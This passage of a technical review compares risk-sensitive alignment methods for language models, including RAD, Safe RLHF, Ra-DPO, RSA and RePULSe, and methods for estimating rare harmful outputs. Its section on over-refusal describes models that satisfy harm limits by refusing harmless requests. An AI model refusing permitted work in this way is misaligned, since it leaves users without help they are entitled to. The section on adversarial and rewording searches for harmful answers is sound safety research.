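RAD's gradient also depends more on how costs rank than on how large they are. The exact derivative of a quantile requires dividing by the probability density of the costs at that point. This density is unknown, so Chittepu and colleagues leave out the division. Suppose four responses have costs of 0, 1, 2 and 50, all lower than the matching quantiles of the reference. With equal weights, RAD adds λ, 0.75λ, 0.5λ and 0.25λ to their rewards. If the 50 were a 500 and still lower than its reference quantile, these bonuses would be the same. With the division, the bonuses would fall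 in proportion to the cost. Leaving it out therefore limits the influence of a single absurd score, but also weakens the correction for an exceptionally harmful response.

### RAD compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and used the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version as the reference model. The reference model's average cost was about 0, so they set κ = 10 for RAD and τ = −10 for Safe RLHF. They trained RAD with seven sets of weights, using three random seeds for each.

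The table gives the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, followed by the reduction in average cost compared with Safe RLHF. A negative number means RAD's average cost was higher. The last column gives wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful. The ± figures are standard deviations over seeds.

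| Training | Rated safe | Reduction in average cost | HarmBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55% | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93 ± 0% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 ± 5% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, VaR | 88 ± 10% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| RAD, CVaR | 97 ± 0% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, linear | 94 ± 3% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| RAD, Wang | 96 ± 0% | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
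| RAD, power | 96 ± 1% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| RAD, exponential | 96 ± 1% | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

With CVaR weights, 3% of answers were rated harmful, compared with 7% under Safe RLHF, and results varied little across seeds. Judging from the reported differences, RAD also reduced the CVaR of costs, relative to the SFT model, by about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did.

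RAD with CVaR weights achieved only about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost, but this isn't evidence of more harm. RAD had the lower CVaR, so its higher average must come from the 90% of answers outside the worst tenth. At least 93% of each policy's answers were rated safe, so this 90% was all safe under both methods, with costs that were less negative under RAD. A limit on average cost rewards lowering the cost of answers that are already safe, which may have little value.

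The evidence from HarmBench is weaker. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a lead of 3.7 points. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 7.8 points for wins, 6.6 for losses and only 2.1 for ties. Runs with more wins therefore had fewer losses, and the lead had a standard deviation of about 14 points. With three seeds, its standard error is about 8 points, more than twice the lead, so the test can't show which method was safer on unfamiliar prompts. Power weights gave a clearer lead of 9.7 points, with a standard error of about 3, but this is the best result of seven versions.

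Using a limit mattered much more than the choice among these limits. Safe RLHF won 68.1% of the HarmBench comparisons against the SFT model and lost 11.5%, while the CVaR version of RAD won 72.9% and lost 11.4% against the same model.

Safe RLHF and RAD differ in their optimisers as well as their constraints. Safe RLHF used PPO with a critic, while RAD used a simpler policy gradient that compares two responses to each prompt. RAD with equal weights is a better control for the effect of tail weighting because it uses the same optimiser as the CVaR version. The share of answers rated safe was five points higher for the CVaR version than for this control, but the control's standard deviation was also five points.

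The meaning of "safe" in the table depends on how the researchers trained the cost model. They say they followed the Safe RLHF procedure, but also that they used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't include the safety labels. Without those labels, a cost of 0 would not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. Each prompt's costs would also include an arbitrary constant, which matters because RAD pools the costs of all prompts to form the tail.

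The CVaR, VaR and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by how often each version's answer to a prompt had the higher reward. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe answers, but the Wang, power and exponential weights gave most of the gain in safety without a clear loss in helpfulness.

### Targets at chosen quantiles

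RAD uses a single weighted total, so improvement at one quantile can make up for a lack of improvement at another. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets the user set separate targets for improvement at any quantile, for one reward or several, and adds terms to the reward that enforce the targets.

A developer can build a quantile target into the reward because the target limits a probability, and a probability is an average over responses. Requiring the 0.05-quantile of a safety reward to be at least 1 is the same as allowing at most 5% of responses to score below 1. The developer can enforce this with a penalty $\lambda_1$ on each response that scores below 1, raising $\lambda_1$ until at most 5% do. A second target, such as a median of at least 3, adds a penalty $\lambda_2$ on each response that scores below 3. A response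 that scores 0 then incurs both penalties, and one that scores 2 incurs only $\lambda_2$.

These penalties change in steps, so a response that scores −50 receives the same penalty as one that scores 0. Adding a target at a lower quantile helps, but severity beyond the lowest target still doesn't change the penalty.

Wang, Du and colleagues tested their method on conversation and code generation, where a rare bad output might be abusive text or insecure code. They report significantly better quality at the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. Because the method sets its targets on learned rewards, these gains still need checking against human judgements or working exploits.

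### Setting the threshold

A limit on harm and a penalty on harm are closely related. With a limit, the developer chooses the acceptable level of harm and training finds the penalty weight λ, whereas with a penalty on the CVaR of harm, the developer chooses the weight and training determines the level. RA-RLHF doesn't let the developer set either one directly, because α only determines which responses count.

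A limit such as "at most 1% of answers may be harmful" is easier to explain to a regulator or a customer than an average cost of −10, whose units have no clear meaning. RAD's κ is even harder to interpret because it measures improvement over a particular reference policy. The same κ might be too lenient for a model that starts out harmful and unreachable for one that is already safe.

The right threshold also depends on how the model is used. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, argue that desirable levels of alignment vary between ethnic groups, industry sectors and groups of users. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to trade reward against cost during decoding without changing the base model. A hospital and a games company could then use the same weights with different settings, although someone would still have to decide who may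 change the settings.

Once a policy satisfies the limit, further training does little to make it safer. Dai and colleagues saw this in their third round, when the model was already safe enough and training mostly maintained its harmlessness while improving helpfulness. A tail-average reward continues to favor safer policies. Stopping at the limit is an advantage if the threshold is right, but a weakness if it is too lenient.

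### When training misses the limit

If no policy can satisfy the limit, λ keeps rising and the reward has less and less influence. Suppose a cost model wrongly flags 3% of answers whatever the policy does, and the developer allows only 1%. During training, the policy will become less helpful and move ever further from the reference policy without reaching the target. A developer should therefore set a maximum for λ, or stop training and reconsider the threshold when λ stays high.

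Training can also end with costs above a limit that other methods meet. Keswani and colleagues compared their CVaR-based method with several other algorithms on simulated walking robots, with a cost limit of 25. On two tasks, one of the other algorithms finished with costs of 40.5 and 44.6, while their method had costs of 3.6 and 0. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) notes that alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier often makes language-model training unstable and sensitive to its settings.

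The small-sample bias described earlier causes another problem for tail limits. Keswani and colleagues update λ using the CVaR of recent episodes. With few episodes, the measured CVaR can satisfy the limit while the true CVaR exceeds it, in which case λ will fall too soon.

For these reasons, a limit used in training needs a separate check afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds one to Safe RLHF, using an upper confidence bound on held-out data, but it checks only the average cost. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead calibrate a finished model so that a weighted average of its loss quantiles stays within a limit with high confidence. Their method also corrects for differences between human and automatic scores, which a limit on the cost model alone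 can't do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, take a stepwise approach, which belongs with the risks in the next section.

### Over-refusal as a cost

The easiest way to satisfy a limit on harm is often to refuse. A useless refusal can be among the worst responses when the objective is a tail average of a reward that includes helpfulness. But when harm is limited separately, a refusal scores low on harm, so it never enters the tail and only lowers the average reward. That average will barely change if the model always refuses the harmless requests of a small group of users.

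Errors in the cost model make this worse. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on comparisons between answers has to give one the higher cost even when both are harmless. In one example, a user was writing a book with a jailbreak scene. The answer was labelled safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while the paper's own model scored it 0.05. This is a hand-picked example from a paper on a competing method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, their combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, agreed with the human safety labels on 85.8% of answers, so it was wrong on about one in seven.

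A tail limit is more sensitive than an average limit to errors in the cost model. Suppose every answer is harmless, but the cost model gives 8% of them a cost of 3 and the rest a cost of −2. The average is −1.6, which satisfies a limit of 0. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2, so the policy fails a CVaR limit of 0 until it cuts the share of wrongly flagged answers to 4%. If refusals cost −2, it can do this by refusing half of the requests that lead to those answers, which makes nobody safer. An average limit is less sensitive because the low costs of other answers offset the scoring errors, but they can offset real harm in the same way.

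A developer can add a second constraint to limit over-refusal. This requires a set of prompts that people have labelled harmless and a limit on the share the policy refuses, perhaps 2%. A second multiplier then raises the penalty for refusing whenever the policy exceeds that limit. If refusals fall mainly on one group of users or one subject, the developer can instead limit the CVaR of refusal rates across groups.

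The two limits can conflict when the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose 5% of all requests are harmful, another 5% are harmless but look identical, and the model recognises all other requests as harmless. If it refuses a fraction f of the ambiguous requests, it wrongly refuses 5f% of all requests and gives harmful answers to 5(1 − f)%. These always add up to 5%, so the model can't keep both below 2%. Changing the weights on the two kinds of error would only reduce one by increasing the other. To reduce both, the model needs more information, such as the user's answer to a clarifying question.

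## Risk over the steps of a sequence

The limits in the previous section apply to the score of a finished answer. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, and an agent that runs code or deals with customers may take hundreds of steps before anyone can score the result. Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the total score of the episode. Nested risk applies the measure again at each step, to the risk-adjusted value of everything that follows. The two are always equivalent when the measure is the mean, but they can lead to different actions when it is CVaR.

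### A plan that changes halfway

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use a small example that also shows why sequences are difficult for CVaR. In half of all episodes, an agent receives a reward of 10 and has nothing to decide. In the other half, it must choose between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%. At α = 0.7, the static CVaR of the reward depends on when the agent calculates it:

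| When the agent calculates CVaR | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.9 | −7.1 |
| On reaching the choice | 0 | 14.3 |

At the start, a plan to gamble wins 100 in 30% of episodes, so the average over the worst 70% includes all the losses and none of the wins. Once the agent reaches the choice, it has a 60% chance of winning, and half of those wins fall within the worst 70% of outcomes from that point. An agent that planned to play safe will therefore gamble if it recalculates there. This reversal is an example of time inconsistency.

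Dynamic programming, the standard method for sequential problems, also fails because of this reversal. It finds the best final action in every situation and then works backwards. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the principle behind this method does not hold for CVaR. Here, working backwards would mean choosing the gamble before considering the other half of the episodes. RA-RLHF mostly avoids this problem because it selects whole responses by their total return.

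### Carrying the threshold forward

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids this problem. For a fixed value of the formula's threshold η, the best policy minimises the average shortfall of the total reward below η. That is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works if the agent tracks how much reward it still needs to reach η. If η is 10 and the first step earns 3, the agent still needs 7. The planner solves the problem for each starting η and keeps the best result.

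In the example, the best η at α = 0.7 is 10. The safe action then has a shortfall of 10, and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.4 × 60 = 24. The agent stays with the safe action because winning 100 is no better than reaching 10. Hau and colleagues confirm that this approach, called state augmentation, remains correct. However, it is harder to compute because the remaining threshold can be any number.

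A threshold on total harm can also let an agent cause more harm on later tasks without penalty if it caused little on earlier ones. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and a threshold of 10, and it finishes nine tasks without causing any harm. Harm of up to 10 on the last task would leave the overshoot at zero, so the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid it. If the total has already passed 10, each further unit of harm counts equally and the agent becomes risk-neutral.

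### Carrying the tail fraction forward

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, carried the tail fraction forward instead of the threshold. They started from a result by Pflug and Pichler for a fixed policy. If the first step leads to state s with probability p(s), then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_\xi\sum_s p(s)\,\xi(s)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s)}(R\mid s),$$

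where each ξ(s) is between 0 and 1/α and $\sum_s p(s)\xi(s)=1$. The overall tail takes a different share of each branch. For the safe plan at α = 0.7, the worst 70% contains every episode with a choice and 40% of the others, so the two branches have tail fractions of 1 and 0.4.

To choose actions as well as evaluate them, Chow and colleagues worked backwards, picking the best action for each combination of state and tail fraction. Tail fractions lie between 0 and 1, so a grid of values can cover them. One run gives a policy for every starting α. They claimed that the method finds the best possible policy, and several later algorithms relied on that claim.

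Hau and colleagues showed that the claim is false. The next table uses their example at α = 0.5. Each row gives the average reward in the tail when the branch with the choice has the stated share of the tail's weight.

| Weight on the branch with the choice | Safe action | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

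The CVaR of each plan is the lowest value in its column, which is 0 for the safe action and −14 for the gamble. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm takes the lowest value in the last column, 4, which no policy can achieve. It picks the action separately for each weight, as if the agent could see the worst reweighting before acting. A finer grid doesn't fix this. At a weight of 0.6 the two actions tie, so the algorithm may even return the gamble.

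The decomposition still gives the right CVaR for a policy fixed in advance, and Hau and colleagues prove that a similar one for VaR can also find the best policy. Godbout and Durand (2025) studied the failure further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* and showed that when a policy's actions depend on the carried tail fraction, the calculated value can exceed the policy's true CVaR. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting α, and recommend training a separate policy for each intended level of risk. Their result doesn't rule out the adjustable language-model policy of Liu and colleagues, which takes the starting α as input at every step.

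### Why the exponential form has no such problem

The tilted risk needs no extra state. For costs $C_1$ and $C_2$ at two successive steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(C_1+C_2)}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{tC_1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tC_2}\mid\text{step 1}\big]\Big].$$

Taking logs and dividing by t gives

$$\rho_t(C_1+C_2)=\rho_t\big(C_1+\rho_t(C_2\mid\text{step 1})\big),$$

so the static and nested versions are the same. In the example, the episodes without a choice add the same amount to the exponential average under either plan and can't affect which plan is better. At t = 0.01, the gamble is worth a certain reward of 12.8, so the agent will gamble whether it decides early or late. At t = 0.02, the gamble is worth −7.8, and the agent refuses it both times.

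### How nested CVaR compounds

Nested CVaR has a similar structure. Over two steps it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C_1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_2\mid\text{step 1})\big).$$

An agent can optimise it by working backwards, so its plan doesn't change halfway, but this usually makes the agent much more cautious. Suppose each step independently has a 10% chance of a loss of 1, and α = 0.1.

| Steps | Mean total loss | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
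|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.5 | 100 |

Nested CVaR assumes that every step is one of the bad ones, so with ten steps and α = 0.1 it puts all the weight on an event with a probability of one in ten billion. Chow and colleagues explain the difference between static and nested CVaR by imagining an adversary who changes the probabilities at each step. Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 1/α, while nested CVaR allows a new factor of up to 1/α at every step. Over 100 steps at α = 0.1, this raises the limit from 10 to $10^{100}$.

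To keep the overall limit at 10 over 100 steps, a developer would have to set the per-step tail fraction to 0.977. The nested CVaR in the table would then be 10.2, making it less cautious than the static version. A per-step tail fraction that suits a short reply may therefore be far too strict for a long one.

Nested CVaR isn't always the more cautious of the two, even at the same α. In the gamble example at α = 0.7, the gamble has a nested CVaR of 11.2 and the safe action has one of 2.9. The nested agent is consistent because it plans to gamble from the start.

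### Tokens, tools and other people

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a token to the text has only one possible result, so within a single reply all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. A risk measure over the next state therefore has no effect within a reply if the token is already chosen. It must apply to the choice of token instead.

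Tools and other people add randomness that the policy doesn't control. Suppose an agent backs up files and then deletes the originals, and the backup silently fails once in a thousand times. Checking the backup before deleting anything removes that risk, but choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't. A tail objective over whole episodes can favour the extra check, whereas a risk measure over token choices alone doesn't specifically reward it.

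### Risk-aware direct preference optimisation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, bring nested risk to single replies through a method called Ra-DPO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is −log σ(u), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) and

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

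Ra-DPO adds a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference at each token. Writing $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before position t, and Φ for the risk measure, the new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(u-c\,\beta\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]\Big),\qquad D(y)=\sum_t\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\Big).$$

The first version has c = 1. The second uses values of c from 0.3 to 0.9 and treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the new term only reduces drift along the rejected answer.

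If Φ is the mean, D is a sum of KL divergences, and the method becomes the earlier token-level DPO (TDPO). CVaR concentrates on the tokens that training has made much rarer. Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training changes these to 94%, 5.9% and 0.1%. The mean drift is 0.02, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.80, mostly because the third token is now ten times rarer. The penalty doesn't depend on whether that token would have begun a useful warning or a threat.

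The derivation of this loss also has a gap. The paper's nested objective averages over token choices and applies Φ to the next state, where it has no effect in text. The derivation later applies Φ to the token choices instead. This substitution is guaranteed to be exact only when Φ is the mean, so the loss is better understood as a practical penalty on drift than as the solution to a nested CVaR problem.

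Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews and trained two Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) on the HH-RLHF dialogues. The CVaR settings ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, which correspond to tail fractions of 0.05 to 0.01 under the paper's formula. Ra-DPO generally matched or beat TDPO at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

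On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the second version won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. TDPO's second version won 52.2%, and DPO won 44.7%. A model with 12 billion parameters judged the answers against those of a preview version of GPT-4. Most of these small models beat GPT-4, which makes the judge hard to trust.

None of these tests measures harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content, because its purpose is to protect the model's existing abilities from drift. They suggest combining it with methods that model harm separately.

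### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, follows that suggestion. It first trains a policy for helpfulness, then trains it again on judgements of harmlessness, with the helpful policy as the new reference. An earlier method, SACPO, takes the same two steps with ordinary DPO. In a practical variant of both methods, developers average the weights of the helpful model and a model with stronger safety training.

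RSA's theory limits a nested risk of harm, but its loss has almost the same form as Ra-DPO's and still applies the risk measure to ratios of token probabilities. The loss's only information about harm is which of two answers the annotators judged less harmful, so it doesn't account for severity. A pair gets the same label whether the worse answer is rude or explains how to build a bomb.

The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, then judged the helpfulness of answers to 129 ordinary prompts and the harmlessness of answers to 83 provocative ones. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead normally means an expected win rate of 64%. The mixing weight sets the balance between the two averaged models.

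| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1000 | 1000 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 1214 | 981 |
| Ra-DPO, helpfulness only | 1257 | 983 |
| Safe RLHF, final model | 1047 | 1243 |
| SACPO, mixing weight 0.90 | 1177 | 1430 |
| RSA, mixing weight 0.90 | 1321 | 1437 |
| SACPO, mixing weight 0.95 | 1190 | 1471 |
| RSA, mixing weight 0.95 | 1318 | 1391 |

Controlling drift alone did not improve safety. Ra-DPO scored almost the same as DPO on harmlessness and slightly below the starting model. RSA beat SACPO mainly on helpfulness, by 144 points at a mixing weight of 0.90 and 128 at 0.95. On harmlessness, it was 7 points ahead at 0.90 and 80 behind at 0.95. SACPO, which has no risk measure, had the highest harmlessness rating of all 26 models tested, at 1471. RSA balances helpfulness and harmlessness better at some settings, but these ratings don't show that it is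 safer.

Less drift could also explain a difference in the sample answers. Two of SACPO's answers from averaged weights ended in long runs of repeated phrases, while RSA's answers to the same prompts stayed coherent. But RSA's answers weren't always safer. When asked how to smuggle goods, its averaged model warned against smuggling but also mentioned hiding the goods from customs officials.

Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA suppresses rare, severe harm, and support this with box plots in which RSA's harmlessness scores are less spread out. The plots cover 83 prompts in eight categories, about ten in each. If the model answered each prompt once, a failure that occurs in 1% of answers would have a 57% chance of appearing at least once, and one that occurs in 0.1% of answers would have an 8% chance. The narrower spread is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about failures this rare. Sampling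 each prompt many times and reporting the CVaR of the harm scores would test the claim directly.

A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions covering 27 risk scenarios. The reported scores measure how well a model recognises danger, not how harmful its own outputs are.

| Training | Unsafe cases detected | Safe cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 39.7% |
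| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA with tilted risk | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |

The CVaR version raised far fewer false alarms than SACPO, but it still flagged about half of the safe cases. It also missed slightly more unsafe cases than SACPO did.

The comparison with SACPO can't isolate the effect of the risk measure, because RSA also adds the token-level drift penalty. The missing control is RSA with mean drift in place of CVaR. If that version did equally well, the benefit would come from penalising drift rather than from giving extra weight to the tail.

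## Failures too rare to appear in training batches

A tail objective can act directly only on failures that appear in the training batches. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million responses, about one in every 1,950 batches of 512 responses will contain such an answer. A run of 1,500 batches has a 46% chance of containing none.

CVaR caps the weight on each response, so the catastrophic answer makes up at most one part in 100,000 of the tail at α = 0.1. Shrinking α helps only up to a point, because a batch's tail can't be smaller than one response. Even if each update used only the worst response in a batch of 512, the catastrophic answer would appear in only about 0.05% of updates, and the rest would use the worst responses from other batches.

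The uncapped tilt can make up for this rarity once t × severity reaches about 14, where severity is the failure's loss minus the loss of an ordinary answer. This works only in a batch that contains the failure.

Training also produces fewer failures to learn from as it succeeds. Suppose a bad answer has a loss of 1 and occurs with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where z is the only parameter. The gradient of the mean loss is p(1 − p), so when p is small, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers z by about p. This lowers p by about p², so 1/p grows by about 1 per step. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about 900 steps, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000.

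### A second model that produces the failures

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) proposes RePULSe, a method for supplying examples of these rare failures. While the policy trains, a second language model, the proposal, learns to give low-reward answers to the same prompts. Training then lowers the policy's probability of giving those answers.

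The proposal learns to imitate a target distribution,

$$\sigma(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-t\,r(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-t\,r(x,y)}\big]} .$$

The factor π favours answers the policy is likely to give, and the exponential favours answers with low rewards. Suppose a one-in-a-million answer has a reward 10 points below all the others. The target distribution gives it a probability of about 2% at t = 1 and 99.8% at t = 2.

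Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy answers each prompt several times and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, with the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline.
2. The proposal answers the same prompts. Each answer gets a weight proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-t\,r(x,y)}/q(y\mid x)$, where q is the proposal's own probability of giving it. The weights for each prompt add up to 1.
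3. A further update lowers the policy's log-probability of each of these answers in proportion to its weight.
4. The proposal takes a step towards the target distribution.

The policy therefore moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

averaged over prompts, where b is the baseline and c sets the strength of the second term. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary training.

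The second term is closely related to the tilted risk. The gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e^{-tr}]$ is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}[\nabla\log\pi]$, and that logarithm is t times the tilted risk of the loss −r. Apart from sampling error, RePULSe therefore minimises the mean loss plus ct times the tilted risk of each prompt's answers, and its new part is the way it obtains samples.

In the one-parameter example, the second term lowers z by about c at every step, however small p is, if the target distribution is almost entirely the bad answer. With c = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in p takes about 230 steps. Progress slows once p is too small for the exponential to offset, which happens at about one in a million when t × severity = 14.

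Zhao and colleagues train the proposal to minimise KL(σ ‖ q), which heavily penalises missing any kind of answer that is common under the target. Minimising KL(q ‖ σ) instead could let the proposal concentrate on one kind of bad answer and miss the rest. The proposal still has to sample a failure before it can learn to produce it more often. Moderately bad answers can lead it towards worse ones of a similar kind, but may not lead it to an isolated failure.

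### RePULSe at an equal sample budget

RePULSe draws two sets of answers at each step, so a step takes roughly twice as much computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates. They compared it with PPO, the basic policy gradient (REINFORCE), and REINFORCE on rewards transformed to penalise low scores more. They also tested a version of RePULSe that used the policy itself as the proposal.

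In a toy test, DistilGPT2 continued one short prompt by at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. PPO and REINFORCE lowered this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability than either, with nearly the same average reward.

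Two larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. RePULSe went through them twice and the other methods four times.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which an answer is bad | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test answers per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
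| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

For each method, the researchers tried several settings and plotted the average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty, against the share of bad answers. They drew each method's curve through the settings that no other setting of that method beat on both measures. RePULSe had a better trade-off with both models, though with the smaller model only at low rates of bad answers. Plotting CVaR instead of the share of bad answers led to similar conclusions. RePULSe also beat the version without a separate proposal, so the benefit doesn't come from the extra loss term alone. An automated adversarial attack on ten held-out prompts appeared to succeed less often against RePULSe, but ten prompts are too few to say much about other attacks.

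These two tests can't measure one-in-a-million failures. If none of 10,000 answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The case for using RePULSe against much rarer failures therefore rests on the toy test and the theory.

The comparison also depends on how close training is to convergence. Zhao and colleagues chose strong KL penalties so that the policies would nearly converge with limited computation. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat methods trained on two passes through the prompts, but it fell far short of those trained on four. They expect RePULSe to outperform the other methods with enough computation, but they didn't test this. They also warn that a better-trained starting model might give the proposal too few bad answers to learn from.

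Both models are small, and an answer counts as bad if it scores below a threshold on the same reward model used to train the policy. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold low after reading sample outputs, so that most answers below it were plainly bad. The count therefore leaves out milder failures and any harmful answer that the reward model scores well. The proposal model is also a risk, since a capable model trained to give harmful answers could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

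### Searching for bad outputs and bad inputs

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model fail and adds them to the training data. RePULSe takes the prompts as given and searches for bad answers to them. Which search works better depends on where the failures are. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million, sampling more answers to ordinary prompts won't reveal the failure, but a search over prompts might. If the model instead fails on every prompt once in a million answers, no prompt is worse than another, and only a search over answers will help.

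In real models, the same failure can be nearly impossible to sample under one wording of a request and common under another. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million attempts. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 28%. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which is too few to confirm the one-in-eight-million figure.

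The two searches can be combined. Zhao and colleagues suggest running RePULSe on prompts that an adversarial search finds. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks that draw only one answer per prompt might succeed with fewer prompts if they drew more answers to each.

Neither search estimates how often a failure will occur in use, and a developer also needs that estimate when deciding whether to release a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimising for a failure can find cases too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

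### Estimating the rate with an unsafe model

Importance sampling can measure a rare failure with far fewer samples than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues draw k answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, q, and estimate the original model's failure probability as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio corrects for how much more often the unsafe version gives each answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of containing even one failure.

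The method can go wrong if the unsafe model rarely gives some of the harmful answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second no more often than before. With 500 samples per estimate, about 95% of estimates will miss the second kind and come out at roughly half the true rate. The other 5% will include it, usually once, and come out about ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased because these large overestimates offset the more common underestimates.

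*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of training a second one. It periodically groups the partly written answers and shifts the sampling budget away from common kinds. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general framework for such methods and calls the field "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

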